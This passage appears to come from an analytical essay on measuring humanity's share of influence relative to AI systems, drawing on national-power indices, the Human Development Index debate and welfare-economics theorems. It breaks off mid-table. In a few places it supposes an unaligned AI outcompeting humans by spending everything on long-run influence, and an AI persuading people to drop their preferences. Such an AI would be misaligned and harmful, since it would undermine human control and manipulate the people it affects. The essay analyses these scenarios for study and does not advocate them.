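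Restrepo nevertheless finds that AGI would not make workers as a group poorer if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. In an efficient economy, such a move can't raise total output, so these workers must already earn at least as much as they would in the zone. Individual workers could still lose a great deal.

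The argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo argues that the total of wages and income from such resources would still not fall, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also conclude that labour's share would plummet but wages could go up or down, depending partly on how much natural resources matter.

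Workers' leverage could also disappear suddenly. If progress depends on better algorithms rather than more compute, people with a skill that AI still lacks may earn very high wages for a while, because only they can do some bottleneck work. When AI learns the last task that needs the skill, their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Their wages just before then would be a very poor guide to their future influence.

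Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would benefit even as a group. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but the world has already automated a good deal of work. Wages have also tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would still be paid what their work adds to output. If the owners of AI systems became rich enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules that determine who gets paid.

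## What tests of national power show about rival measures

Scholars of international relations were trying to add up soldiers, steel and money to compare countries' power long before anyone asked about AI's share of influence. They can test a measure against two centuries of wars and disputes by checking whether the side it ranks higher tends to win.

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as the extent to which A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. To apply this definition, researchers would have to know what B would have done without A, which they can't observe. Most measure resources instead and hope they track power in Dahl's sense.

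### Soldiers, steel and people

The most widely used measure is the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), which dates from 1972. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the official data set, covers 1816 to 2022 and has six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. A country's CINC score is the average of its shares of the six world totals:

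CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A country would score 1 if it had all of the world's people, soldiers, steel and so on. The United States in 1945 had the highest score in the data, according to the manual page for peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software tool that researchers use to load the data.

No single component can contribute more than a sixth to the score, but an error in one can still make the score misleading. A typing error once listed Russia as having 15.2 million soldiers in 2000, when it had about 1 million. Fixing it cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

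The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence, and treats material capabilities as only one source of it. The project's index leaves out political institutions, which affect how efficiently a country uses its resources, and geography, which matters differently for each pair of countries. It also relies on the assumption that equal amounts of something contribute equally to capability, which the codebook calls sometimes questionable. The project's researchers wanted to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, not to build the best predictor of success in war or diplomacy, although many other researchers have used the index as if it were one.

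CINC's best-known failure is that it shows China overtaking the United States as the world's leading power in 1995, when the American economy was about ten times the size of China's at market exchange rates. By 2010, China's score was one and a half times that of the United States. China scored so well because it had many people and soldiers and made a lot of steel. It now makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone adds about nine percentage points to its score.

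GDP avoids the problem with steel because it counts whatever an economy produces, but it misses some sources of power. North Korea accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the world economy, yet other governments give it far more attention than that share would suggest because it has nuclear weapons.

### Gross and net resources

CINC and GDP are gross measures, so they count a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend on production itself, on feeding and caring for its people (subsistence) and on keeping order at home (internal security). The political scientist Michael Beckley objected to this in a 2018 article, "The Power of Nations", arguing that only what remains is available for influencing others. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of Beckley's book on the same subject, describes the method as a balance sheet of assets and liabilities.

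Nobody has good figures for these costs going back to 1816, so Beckley used a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. He reasoned that a country with high output per person is probably efficient and has a lot left over after meeting basic needs. If Y is GDP and N is population, the proxy equals Y²/N, so if two countries have the same GDP but one has twice as many people, that country gets half the score.

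Two invented countries show how much this matters. The last row subtracts a subsistence cost of $1,500 per person directly.

| | Country A | Country B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 billion | 50 million | A, 20 times |
| GDP | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | A, 1.3 times |
| GDP per person | $2,000 | $30,000 | B, 15 times |
| GDP × GDP per person (A = 1) | 1 | 11.25 | B, 11 times |
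| GDP minus subsistence | $0.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion | B, 2.9 times |

China and Britain in 1870 are a real example. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's GDP was almost twice Britain's, but that its GDP per person was only about a sixth as high. By Beckley's proxy, Britain was therefore about three times as powerful. Britain had already beaten China in two wars, so the net measure describes that rivalry much better than GDP does.

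The table also shows that the proxy gives different results from subtracting costs directly. The proxy makes B eleven times as powerful as A, while direct subtraction makes it less than three times as powerful. The proxy gives an absurd result if B annexes A peacefully and nothing else changes. The combined country has a GDP of $3.5 trillion and 1.05 billion people, and it scores about 2.9 on the proxy, compared with 11.25 for B alone. B's measured power therefore falls by three quarters even though it has gained $2 trillion of output a year. With direct subtraction, the combined country has $1.9 trillion left over, exactly the sum of what the two had before.

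*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online course, describes a measure by Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) similar to the one in the last row. This measure, surplus domestic product, is GDP minus the minimum a country must spend to keep its population alive. It penalizes large, poor countries less than the proxy does, but someone has to decide what the minimum is.

### Which measure picks the winner

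One of Beckley's three tests of the proxy was a set of case studies of great-power rivalries in which gross and net measures disagreed about who was ahead. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) lists three pairs of countries that the proxy and CINC rank in opposite orders. The proxy puts Germany ahead of Russia in 1905, Japan ahead of China in 1930 and the United States ahead of the Soviet Union in 1975, and few historians would prefer CINC's order.

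Case studies leave room for choosing convenient examples, so Beckley also looked at bilateral wars and militarised disputes from 1816 to 2010. (A militarised dispute is a confrontation in which a state threatens, displays or uses military force, usually without a full war.) The side with more net resources won 78% of the wars and 70% of the disputes, while the side with the higher CINC score won 70% and 64%. The net proxy outperformed the gross measures, including GDP, by 8 to 10 percentage points on wars and 6 points on disputes. Beckley then repeated earlier studies that had included a measure of power, substituting the net proxy, which also performed better there.

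The net proxy improves on CINC, but only slightly. By the usual count, fewer than a hundred wars between states took place in that period, so the 8-point difference represents at most about eight wars. A coin flip would pick the winner half the time, compared with 70% for CINC and 78% for the net proxy. The side that scored lower on the net proxy still won more than a fifth of the wars.

A different count of wars gives a similar figure. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with more military strength and population won 71% of the time. When the weaker side used an unconventional strategy, usually guerrilla warfare against a conventional army, it won almost 64% of the time. No measure of resources, gross or net, could have predicted that reversal, because it came from how the weaker side fought. The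 reversal is also a reason for caution about the copying argument, because the stronger armies had more of nearly everything and still lost to opponents whose strategy they did not or could not match.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, reported a much worse result for CINC. They found that the capability ratio, the standard way to compare two countries' military power, was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. This can be consistent with CINC's 64% because many disputes end in a stalemate, and a measure can be fairly good at predicting which side would win but poor at predicting whether either will.

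Carroll and Kenkel used the same underlying data but, instead of weighting the components equally, used machine learning to estimate from past disputes how each one affected the outcome. An algorithm of this kind can give soldiers more weight than steel, or count a large population as an advantage only if the country can arm it. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio, so part of CINC's weakness came from how it combined the data.

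To check that the new score was useful for more than predicting disputes, they put it into 18 earlier analyses that had used the standard measure as a control. It usually improved the fit, both to the cases used to estimate the model and to cases held back for testing. In a separate replication, the new score reversed a conclusion of a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state that benefits least from existing arrangements has most of the power.

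The DOE score, however, is the probability of an outcome if two particular countries have a dispute, not a share. If country A has an 80% chance of beating country B, it doesn't follow that A holds 80% of anything, and A's chance against a third country could be quite different. However well such a score predicts outcomes, it doesn't give a single figure for humanity's share of all influence.

### A broader index and the rise of China

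Moyer and colleagues accept that Beckley's proxy improves on CINC but give several examples in which the proxy goes badly wrong. It rates Kuwait as 30% more powerful than Iraq in 1990, the year Iraq overran Kuwait in two days. It rates Singapore as equal to Turkey, which has a military nearly ten times as large and twice the GDP. It gives North Korea less than 0.0001% of world power in 2019. The proxy favours small, rich countries and takes no account of weapons.

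Their own DiME index (for diplomacy, military and economy) adds more components. It averages a country's share of five world totals, each with a weight of 20%:

- diplomatic representation abroad
- military spending
- nuclear weapons, counted as the logarithm of the number plus one
- GDP multiplied by GDP per person, at market exchange rates
- trade in goods and services

Because of the logarithm, Pakistan's roughly 160 nuclear warheads in 2020 earned it 59% as many points as the United States got for about 5,800. This helps explain why the index ranks Pakistan ninth that year, while Beckley's proxy leaves it out of the top ten. The logarithm will seem sensible to someone who thinks a few dozen warheads deter an invasion about as well as thousands, but not to someone who cares about winning a nuclear war.

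A broad index can still be inaccurate. One from 1977 rated the Soviet Union twice as powerful as the United States, fourteen years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Moyer and colleagues also chose their weights by judgement. They argue that nobody could build a systematic record of when one country exercises power over another, so there is nothing to calibrate an index against. Their case against Beckley's proxy therefore rests on rankings that look implausible, such as Kuwait's. Those rankings are fair evidence of a flaw, but they don't show that DiME would have picked more winners since 1816.

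People's expectations of China depend on which of these measures they use. China has led on CINC since 1995. The United States still led on both DiME and Beckley's proxy in 2020, with China second. Moyer and colleagues then projected DiME forward under 29 sets of assumptions about factors such as economic growth, military spending and population. China overtook the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. Beckley, however, expects the United States to remain the only superpower for many decades, and probably for the rest of the century.

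People can even agree on the measure and still disagree about what it implies. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* uses Beckley's idea of net resources and agrees that no country will surpass the United States. But it concludes that China will be a far more powerful competitor than any the United States faced in the twentieth century. Beckley asks only who is ahead, while a planner deciding how many ships to build needs to know how large the lead is.

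### What a record of wars leaves out

All these tests have a selection problem. Countries that are obviously outmatched often give way without a fight, so the record leaves out the cases in which power worked best. Suppose 100 quarrels arise. In 80 of them, one side is so much stronger that the other gives in. The remaining 20 are close enough to fight over, and the stronger side wins 12. A researcher who studies only the fights will find that the stronger side gets its way 60% of the time, although the figure for all 100 quarrels is 92%. Selection also affects comparisons between measures, because the measure that best predicts who wins close fights may not be the best at predicting who prevails in other quarrels.

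Reviewers of Beckley's book questioned how much any such number can capture. In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Emma Ashford welcomed the focus on costs but thought the framework had limits. The percentage of GDP that a country spends on defence, for instance, is a poor measure of what its forces can do. Mauro Gilli thought Beckley had understated America's lead by omitting intangible advantages, such as the rule of law and openness to innovation.

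Winning a war is also only one way of shaping the future, and perhaps not the most important. Japan and Germany lost the Second World War, but by 1990 they ranked second and third on Beckley's own proxy, ahead of the Soviet Union, which had helped defeat them. A measure that perfectly predicted the war's outcome would have been a poor guide to which countries would lead the car industry 45 years later.

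### Applying the tests to humans and AI

No comparable record exists of how often the side with more compute prevailed over the side with more land in contests between humans and AI systems, so Carroll and Kenkel's method has no data to fit. Researchers could start collecting narrower outcomes, such as whether investment funds run by AI systems take customers from funds run by people. But weights fitted to those outcomes could go out of date, as the weight on steel did, and they would be used to predict a much larger contest than any in the data.

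The choice of measure probably also matters more for humans and AI than for countries. *The Balance of Power and War* notes that the various measures of national power correlate strongly, so swapping one for another is unlikely to make a massive difference to a study. They correlate partly because every country has some of each resource, and large countries tend to have more of them all. In the earlier example, humans held 95% of conventional capital and 5% of compute. No two countries differ that much, so the finding about countries may not apply to humans and AI.

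Beckley's proxy itself can't be used because it needs a population, and the number of AI agents depends on how AI companies divide up the work. Suppose that people produce $90 trillion a year and AI systems $10 trillion. With 8.2 billion people and 2 billion small AI agents, the human share on the proxy is 95%. If the same chips instead run 20 million large agents and produce the same amount, output per agent is a hundred times higher and the human share drops to 16%, even though the balance of influence hasn't changed.

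The idea of net resources does apply to humans and AI systems. Humans need food, housing, medicine and police before they can spend anything on influence, while AI systems need electricity, cooling and replacement chips. In the example of trade between the two sides, humans earned 158 of 182 units of output, or 87%. If keeping people alive and safe takes 100 units and keeping the AI systems running takes 4, humans have 58 left and AI systems have 20, which makes the human share of net resources 74%.

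That gap need not last, because subsistence depends on the number of people and not on how rich they are. If both incomes and the AI systems' running costs grow tenfold while the population stays the same, humans have 1,480 left and AI systems have 200. The human share of the surplus is then 88%, slightly more than their share of income. Subsistence is therefore a serious handicap only when people's incomes are low compared with what they need.

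Some human liabilities are vulnerabilities rather than expenses. Christiano points out that an AI that aims to do what certain people want must keep those people alive to find out what they want, so it has something extra to defend. But an AI with other goals also relies on complicated infrastructure, and Christiano allows that this reliance could be a greater weakness than people's dependence on ecosystems.

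### Spending on the long run

Rich people buy more than they need to survive, such as holidays, larger houses and better schools, and most of this spending has little effect on what happens in a thousand years. An AI that cares only about the distant future would not spend its resources this way. Christiano gives the example of an unaligned AI that has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the long run, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. Humans then spend 9.9% of the world's resources on the long run and the AI spends 1%, so the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

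If humans hold a share h of all resources and devote a fraction f of it to the long run, and AI systems devote everything, the human share of long-run spending is

hf / (hf + 1 − h)

The table applies this to Christiano's 99% and to the 87% that humans hold in the earlier example.

| Fraction humans spend on the long run | Humans hold 99% | Humans hold 87% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 87% |
| Half | 98% | 77% |
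| A tenth | 91% | 40% |
| A hundredth | 50% | 6% |

Holding a large majority of resources gives humans a good deal of protection. With 99% of resources, they can spend nine tenths of what they have on themselves and still provide most of the long-run spending. If their share falls to 87% and their habits stay the same, they provide only a minority of that spending, so a seemingly modest decline in wealth share can matter a great deal.

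Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI that doesn't change the basic logic of copying, and suggests that a majority could recover some of the advantage by taxing savers. Christiano also thinks, though not confidently, that most short-term human preferences are compatible with defending oneself and gathering resources. Preferences about how to gather resources are more of a problem, because someone unwilling to cheat or pollute may fall behind a competitor who is willing, unless the majority agrees to stop that competitor.

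Whether the advantage comes only once depends on when humans spend. Suppose humans start with 99% of resources and the AI has the other 1%. If humans put a tenth of theirs into a long-run fund at the start, and the fund earns the same return as the AI's investments, the ratio of the fund to the AI's wealth stays at 9.9 to 1 for ever. Suppose instead that everyone earns 10% a year, and humans consume nine tenths of their income each year while the AI reinvests all of its own. Human wealth then grows by 1% a year and the AI's by 10%, so the human share falls to 58% after 50 years and 37% after 60.

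Wei Dai thought that calling the advantage one-time was too glib, even if true. If people would decide on reflection that they ought to have cared much more about the long run, then even a single loss of this kind could deprive them of much of what the universe could have offered. Christiano replied that people failing to understand or care about the long-term future was a real worry, and that AI would give them new opportunities to mess it up.

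## Why combining the measures requires a value judgment

Carroll and Kenkel could use a record of past disputes to estimate how much soldiers and steel should count. Nobody has such a record for humans and AI, so anyone who wants a single figure for humanity's share has to choose a formula, and that choice can change which of two futures looks better for humans.

Suppose humans hold 80% of wealth and 30% of compute in world A, and 50% of each in world B.

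| Formula | World A | World B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: (80 + 30)/2 | 55 | 50 | A |
| Geometric mean: √(80 × 30) | 49 | 50 | B |
| Minimum: the smaller share | 30 | 50 | B |

The formulas differ in how far a gain in one resource can make up for a loss in another. With the arithmetic mean, one percentage point of wealth always makes up for one point of compute. With the geometric mean, a point of the smaller share counts for more. Humans in world A would need about 2.8 extra points of wealth to make up for losing one point of compute. If they held 95% of wealth and 5% of compute, even gaining all the remaining wealth would not be enough. With the minimum, no amount of wealth makes up for lost compute when compute is the smaller share.

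The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, treats averages like these as members of one family. For a wealth share w and a compute share c with equal weights, the family is

[½w^(1−1/σ) + ½c^(1−1/σ)]^(1/(1−1/σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, the same concept that describes how easily producers switch between inputs. The formula becomes the arithmetic mean when σ is infinite, the geometric mean as σ approaches 1, and the minimum as σ approaches 0. Worlds A and B tie when σ is about 1.2. The earlier formula for output, 2LC/(L + C), also belongs to the family, with a σ of 0.5, and it gives world A a score of 44.

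If economists measured σ, they could work out how much humans could produce with 80% of the wealth and 30% of the compute. That would not settle how to combine the measures, because production is only one use of influence. Suppose people get their way on 90 of 100 questions about how to use land, and on 1 of 10 questions about how to design new AI systems. Their share is 83% if every question counts equally, but 50% if the two subjects count equally. Researchers could study how much AI design affects later events, but they could not measure how much those events matter.

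The ranking of the two worlds also depends on whether we divide the human score by the combined score of humans and AI systems. In world A, AI systems hold 20% of wealth and 70% of compute, so their geometric mean is 37, while the human score is 49. Dividing 49 by the total of 86 gives humans a share of 57%, which reverses the ranking and puts world A ahead of world B. The ranking under the minimum reverses too, because humans score 30 and AI systems 20, which gives humans 60%. So before choosing an average, we have to decide whether we want to know how much humans can do with what they hold, or how they compare with AI systems.

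Combining the measures also requires choosing whether to add up people or resources first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes this as a key divide among measures of inequality. In world B, two groups might each hold 25% of wealth and 25% of compute. Each group has a geometric mean of 25, and the two add up to 50. If one group instead holds 45% of wealth and 5% of compute, and the other holds the reverse, each scores 15 and they add up to 30. Humanity holds 50% of each resource in both cases. The lower figure makes sense if the two groups refuse to deal with each other, but not if they can trade freely.

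### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme had to make a similar choice for its Human Development Index, which combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. The programme scores each from 0 to 1. It used the arithmetic mean of the three scores until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean.

A defence of the switch in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (NYU Development Research Institute, 2010) argued that the less people have of something, the more they benefit from an improvement in it, which the old formula did not account for. The economist Martin Ravallion replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (NYU Development Research Institute, 2010) that, with the same data, the new formula considerably lowered the scores of the least developed countries, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa.

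Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean lowers a country's combined score more when its individual scores are low, even if the gaps between them are the same. For a country with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the combined score falls from 0.40 to 0.36. For one with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, it falls only from 0.80 to 0.78.

Ravallion's larger complaint was that UNDP's reports had never discussed the prices implied by the index. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that any index combining income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life, which is the extra income needed to keep the score constant if life expectancy fell by a year. These prices were already low in poor countries, and the 2010 change lowered them further. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2012) reports that the new formula also valued extra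 schooling at many times its economic return.

Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, also criticised the switch. Under the new formula, an increase in life expectancy adds more to the score of a rich, educated country than to that of a poor one, and Anand thought it should count the same everywhere. Fleurbaey replied that anyone would rather spend an extra year with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's, so the year is worth more in Italy. Saving lives in Zimbabwe can still be more urgent because people there are worse off, but that is a separate judgment, which UNDP's list of country scores doesn't include.

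If humans hold 30% of compute, an extra percentage point of compute raises the geometric mean of their compute and wealth shares twice as much when they hold 80% of wealth as when they hold 20%. This weighting is reasonable if people need wealth to make good use of compute. It is harder to defend if compute matters mainly for protection, since poor people need protection at least as much as rich people do.

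The geometric mean also changes sharply when one share is close to zero. Humans with 90% of wealth score 9.5 with 1% of compute, 3 with 0.1%, and 0 with none. Anand raised this problem for the HDI. Fleurbaey thought a score of zero could be right, because some failures are so bad that nothing else matters. But he accepted that the choice of zero point needs either strong arguments or checks that the conclusions don't depend on it. For compute, counted by who directs it, such checks would often fail. Investigators might be unable to tell whether people direct 1% of chips or 0.1%, and the score would be three times higher in the first case than in the second.

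UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean to combine two measures of schooling, because it regards them as perfect substitutes (*Technical Notes*, 2025). How an index groups its components can therefore affect the result. If humans hold 80% of wealth, 30% of compute and 70% of energy, the geometric mean of all three is 55%. If we first take the arithmetic mean of compute and energy, treating them as one resource, the geometric mean of that figure and wealth is 63%.

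These disputes may matter less for countries than the critics feared. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds that the rival formulas rank countries similarly. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* reports that the index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but gives less sensible rankings. People who judge a formula by its trade-offs may therefore choose a different one from people who judge it by its results. But for humanity's share, few results are familiar enough to judge a formula by. Wealth and compute can also move in opposite directions, which is when the formulas disagree most.

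### Rawls's index of primary goods

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked who is worst off in a society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. He measured advantage by *primary goods*, things people want whatever their other aims, such as liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the powers of office. This idea resembles the definition of power as whatever is useful to many agents with different goals.

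Rawls knew that he needed an index to combine these goods, but thought he could keep the problem small. Basic liberties and fair opportunities come first in his theory and everyone has them equally, so they need no weights. The index has to weight only income, wealth and the powers of office, and only for the least advantaged group, since better-off people usually have more of each. To find the weights, Rawls proposed asking which combination a representative member of that group could rationally prefer. He admitted that this relied on intuitive estimates.

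Few of these simplifications help compare the influence of humans and AI, because people don't agree that one resource should come first, and neither side has more of everything.

The economist Kenneth Arrow was sceptical even about Rawls's own case, writing in 1973 that weighting several primary goods is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability". Rawls had chosen to measure goods partly to avoid comparing how happy or satisfied different people are, but Arrow argued that the difficulty returns with just two goods. If one person has more money and another has a more powerful office, we can't say who is better off without deciding how much each good is worth to them.

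In 1988, the economist Douglas Blair worked out which methods of combining primary goods are consistent with Rawls's argument. He found that only very simple and unattractive methods are, and that they make some goods matter far more than others. Such a method might rank people by wealth and consider power only to break ties. Applied to humanity, it would rank keeping 81% of wealth and no power above keeping 80% of wealth and all the power.

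In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson described a dilemma in choosing the weights. If the index uses the same weights for everyone, it measures some people's lives by someone else's idea of what is good, which philosophers call *perfectionism*. If the weights instead follow each person's preferences, the index seems to measure how well people satisfy those preferences. That is a form of *welfarism*, the view Rawls wanted an alternative to.

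Arneson was content to define a person's good by their preferences, so long as they had considered them carefully. He described the good as "an empty basket" that each person fills. Voorhoeve objects that people also care about which preferences they have, and can change them. This matters for any measure of human influence that depends on what people want, because if an AI system persuaded people that they had never cared about making certain decisions, the measure would stop counting the loss of those decisions.

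Rawls called finding the index "a moral and practical problem" rather than a matter of measuring some psychological attribute accurately.

### Fleurbaey's theorem

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, proved a theorem that shows where Arneson's dilemma comes from. It concerns an index that compares people's situations. A situation consists of the bundle of goods a person holds and the person's preferences. The index must meet three conditions, which have more technical names in the paper:

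- *Respect for indifference:* if a person likes two bundles equally, the index ranks the person equally high with either.
- *Own bundles only:* the index compares two people using only their levels of satisfaction with the bundles they hold. What they think of other bundles makes no difference.
- *Order only:* the index uses the order in which people rank bundles and ignores the numbers that describe their satisfaction.

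Any index that meets all three conditions ranks everyone who holds anything as equally well off, no matter how much they hold.

To see why, suppose Ann and Bob each have a satisfaction score of 10 with their own bundles. Choose another bundle, C, that would also give Ann a score of 10. Then imagine someone called Vera, who would score 10 with either C or Bob's bundle. The proof links Ann to Bob in four steps:

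1. Ann with her own bundle ranks equal to Ann with C, by respect for indifference.
2. Ann with C ranks equal to Vera with C, by own bundles only, since both score 10.
3. Vera with C ranks equal to Vera with Bob's bundle, by respect for indifference.
4. Vera with Bob's bundle ranks equal to Bob with that bundle, by own bundles only.

So Ann and Bob rank equal whenever their scores match. (Sometimes every bundle that Ann likes as much as her own is smaller than Bob's in every way. No suitable C exists then, and the proof needs a second imaginary person.)

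Suppose Ann is very poor and scores 2, while Bob is rich and scores 90. Multiplying all of Ann's scores by 45 leaves the order of her preferences unchanged, so an index that depends only on order can't change either. Ann's score is now 90, the same as Bob's, so the four steps apply and the two rank equal.

The "own bundles only" condition discards everything except two satisfaction scores, and the "order only" condition then makes those scores meaningless. So we have to give up one of the conditions to compare people at all.

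Giving up *respect for indifference* permits fixed weights, such as half for wealth and half for compute. Most composite indexes do this, and it is the perfectionist side of Arneson's dilemma. But Kaplow (2007) points out in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?* that departing from a standard based on several kinds of means can generally make everyone better off. Suppose Ann thinks a unit of power is worth 3 units of wealth, and Bob thinks it is worth 7. If Ann gives Bob one unit of power for 5 units of wealth, both are better off by their own standards. Bob's score falls on an index that values power at 4 for everyone, so a rule against lowering his score would forbid a trade that both of them want.

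Giving up the *order only* condition permits comparisons of satisfaction, which is the welfarist side of the dilemma. Satisfaction is a poor measure of influence, because a contented population that decided nothing could score very high. There is also no agreed way to compare a person's satisfaction with an AI system's.

Giving up *own bundles only* avoids both options. The economist John Roemer suggested in 1996 that a third option might exist, and Fleurbaey's theorem shows where to find it. What people think of bundles they don't have is often relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a transfer from Jones to Smith. Jones opposes it and Smith favours it, but we would also like to know whether both think Jones has the better bundle.

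### When more of everything isn't better

Dominance comparisons seem to need no weights, but they can conflict with people's own preferences. If Ann has more wealth and more power than Bob, dominance implies that she is better off. Rawls relied on dominance when he said that better-off people usually have more of each good.

Ann still values a bundle at its wealth plus 3 times its power, and Bob at its wealth plus 7 times its power. Each of them is indifferent between two bundles:

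| Person | Wealth | Power | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 10 | 4 + 30 = 34 |
| Ann | 16 | 6 | 16 + 18 = 34 |
| Bob | 3 | 9 | 3 + 63 = 66 |
| Bob | 17 | 7 | 17 + 49 = 66 |

By dominance, Ann with (4, 10) is better off than Bob with (3, 9), because she has more of both. Bob is equally well off with (3, 9) and (17, 7), so Ann with (4, 10) is also better off than Bob with (17, 7). But Bob with (17, 7) is better off than Ann with (16, 6), because he has more of both. Ann must therefore be better off with (4, 10) than with (16, 6), which contradicts her indifference between those two bundles.

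The same contradiction can arise when tastes differ less. If Bob valued power at 3.2 units of wealth instead of 7, we could build it with bundles that are further apart. Fleurbaey shows that dominance and respect for preferences are compatible only when people agree completely on how to rank the bundles that dominance covers. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, found a related conflict for the rule that transferring goods from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less is an improvement. That rule can also clash with what everyone prefers, even when their preferences hardly differ.

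The contradiction arises only in comparisons between holders with different preferences. If the same people, with the same preferences, come to hold more of everything, they can all agree that they have gained. But a comparison between people today and people in 2100, or between humans and AI systems, has to allow for different preferences. People might have more of everything than their grandparents had, but in a mix that suits them less well than their grandparents' mix suited their grandparents.

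Someone could reply that influence is a range of options, not a bundle of goods to enjoy, so having more of everything should count as having more influence whatever people prefer. Fleurbaey considers this argument for sets of opportunities and isn't convinced, because people should have a say in which opportunities they get. That answer is weaker for flexible influence, because its holders have fewer settled preferences for an index to reflect.

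### Judging only where reasonable weights agree

The economist Amartya Sen proposed accepting an incomplete index. Under his *intersection approach*, a judgment stands only if it holds for every set of weights that someone could reasonably use. Comparisons that depend on which of these weights are used remain undecided.

In the imagined world at the start, humans went from 99% on every measure to 95% of wealth, 20% of compute and 55% of decisions. Every possible set of weights gives a figure below 99%, so humanity's share has fallen. But how far it has fallen depends on the weights, since the new figure could be anything from 20% to 95%.

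The approach cannot rank worlds A and B if it allows every weight, because humans have more wealth in A and more compute in B. We can estimate how common such cases are by drawing each human share in two worlds independently and uniformly from 0 to 100%. Neither world is ahead on every measure in half of all pairs with two measures, three quarters with three, and seven eighths with four. Such cases would be rarer if the measures tended to rise together, and more common if one tended to rise as another fell.

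Narrowing the range of weights produces more verdicts. The next table uses the same random pairs, with two measures and the arithmetic mean.

| Weight on wealth | Pairs with no verdict | Human share in world A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 50% | 30% to 80% |
| 25% to 75% | 30% | 42.5% to 67.5% |
| 40% to 60% | 13% | 50% to 60% |
| Exactly 50% | Almost none | 55% |

Even a loose limit on the weights can be enough to settle whether humanity has kept its share. Suppose humanity has roughly kept its share if the combined figure is still at least 89%, ten points below where it began. In the imagined world, wealth alone gives 95%, so if every weighting is allowed, the verdict depends on which one is chosen. If each of the three measures must have a weight of at least 10%, the figure lies between 31% and 83.5%, so humanity has not kept its share under any allowed weighting. To deny this, someone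 would have to argue that compute and decisions together deserve a weight of at most 15%, or at most 8% if all of it goes to compute.

But the limits on the weights are also value judgments, and someone still has to choose a formula. If the weight on wealth is between 45% and 75%, the arithmetic mean always ranks world A above world B. Over the same range, the geometric mean gives world A a score between 47 and 63, so it doesn't settle which world ranks higher.

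Being unable to rank two worlds is also different from ranking them equal. Suppose that in world C, humans hold 82% of wealth and 32% of compute. If every weight is reasonable, neither A nor C can be ranked against B. Treating both as tied with B would make A and C equal, even though humans hold more of both resources in C than in A.

The intersection approach does not escape the conflict between dominance and preferences either. In *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, Brun and Tungodden (2004) proved that the approach is incompatible with respecting everyone's preferences unless those preferences are identical. The example of Ann and Bob shows why, because (4, 10) is better than (3, 9) and (17, 7) is better than (16, 6) under all positive weights, and those two judgments were enough to produce the contradiction.

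### Asking what people would exchange

Fleurbaey's solution, the *fairness approach*, gives up the "own bundles only" condition. One version starts with a reference bundle, such as one unit of wealth and one of power. For each person, it finds the multiple of the reference bundle that the person likes as much as what they have. People with higher multiples count as better off.

Ann values each copy of the reference bundle at 1 + 3 = 4, so her total of 34 is worth 8.5 copies. Bob values each copy at 1 + 7 = 8, so his total of 66 is worth 8.25. Ann therefore ranks slightly higher with either of her bundles, even when she holds (16, 6) and Bob holds (17, 7). The approach respects preferences and avoids the contradiction by applying dominance only to multiples of the reference bundle.

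Who ranks higher depends on the reference bundle. If the bundle has 10 units of wealth for each unit of power, Ann's holdings are worth 2.6 copies of it and Bob's are worth 3.9, so Bob ranks higher. The order switches when the bundle has 1.25 units of wealth for each unit of power.

Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, responds that the reference need not be arbitrary if ethical principles determine it. In one model of work and leisure, it is determined by the single principle that leaving the market alone should count as a best outcome if everyone is equally productive. Fleurbaey concedes that economists are far from having an ethical theory that determines the reference in every setting.

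For humanity's share, a natural reference is the same percentage of everything. The argument that humans can copy an AI's strategy works most simply when each side holds the same proportion of every resource, so a uniform share has a clear meaning there. We could then ask people which uniform share they would accept in exchange for 80% of wealth and 30% of compute:

| What the person values | Uniform share equal to world A |
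|---|---|
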